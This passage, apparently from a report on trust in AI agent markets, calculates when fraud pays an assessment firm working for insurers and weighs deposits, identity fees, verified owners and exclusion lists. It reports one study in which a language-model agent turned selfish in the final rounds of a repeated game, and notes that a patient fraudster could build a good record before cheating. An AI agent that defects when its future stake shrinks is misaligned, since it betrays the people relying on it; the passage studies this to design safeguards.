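Suppose an assessment firm makes $1,000 a month from honest work, and each month there is a 95 per cent chance that the work will continue into the next. It can expect 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 months of work, worth $20,000. If it cheats, it can return under a new name for $50, but earns nothing for three months, including this one. Its expected loss of profit is:

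$1,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 + 0.95² × $1,000 = $2,853

| What happens after the fraud | Lost profit | New identity | Lost deposit | Fraud pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full income again after 3 months | $2,853 | $50 | $0 | $2,903 |
| The same, with a $2,000 deposit | $2,853 | $50 | $2,000 | $4,903 |
| Full income again after 12 months | $9,193 | $50 | $0 | $9,243 |
| Permanent exclusion | $20,000 | None | $0 | $20,000 |

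The assessor's request for $4,000 would therefore pay in the first case but not in the others. However, if the firm cheated ten insurers on the same day, it would gain $40,000, more than even permanent exclusion would cost it. A good reputation makes this easier because it brings in more customers and larger sums. Gatta and colleagues emphasise that reputation increases both what a firm has to lose and what it can steal.

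A firm that plans to close has little future profit to protect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a single demonstration consistent with this, in which a language-model agent playing a repeated game became slightly more selfish in the ninth round and fully selfish in the last. In the trust game of *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), each round has a fixed chance of being the last, so players can't plan to betray each other in a known final round. The insurer can't create the same uncertainty, because a firm knows when it plans to close.

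An organisation can limit how much it has at risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer that bases payments directly on a public score could lose any amount, because the score sets no ceiling. In the first case in the table, the insurer could keep its unpaid claims on the firm below $2,903. But ten insurers that each followed this rule could lose nearly $29,000 between them, so they would need to share information about their total exposure.

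### Deposits, costly identities and exclusion

Each way of making betrayal more expensive also burdens some honest firms:

| Measure | What it adds | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money to lose after a proven fraud | Small firms without spare cash |
| Fee for each identity | A cost for every fresh start or fake reviewer | Firms that do little business |
| Verified owner | A link between identities with the same owner | Owners without accepted documents |
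| Shared exclusion list | The loss of all future work | Firms that someone wrongly accused |

Deposits are the easiest to adjust, but Gatta and colleagues note that they make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort a firm puts into quality. Deposits also have to suit the size of the job. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent, so a $1 fee for checking each job would be 100 times the median payment.

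Verifying who owns each agent makes it harder for a fraudster to return under a new name, although they can still recruit other people to register. Exclusion is the strongest deterrent in the calculation, but it also does the most harm when an accusation is mistaken. An auditor that blames two agents for one fault, or that must always name a culprit, shouldn't be able to exclude anyone by itself. The accused firm should be able to see the evidence and appeal to a person.

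New firms also need a way to build a record. *AgentReputation* suggests giving them low-stakes work first and requiring a larger deposit for tasks they haven't yet proved they can do. The insurer could start a new assessor on small hail dents, have a person check the estimates, and offer larger jobs as the repair bills confirm the assessor's accuracy. A patient fraudster could build a good record the same way, so the insurer should keep limiting how much it could lose to the assessor, however good the record becomes.
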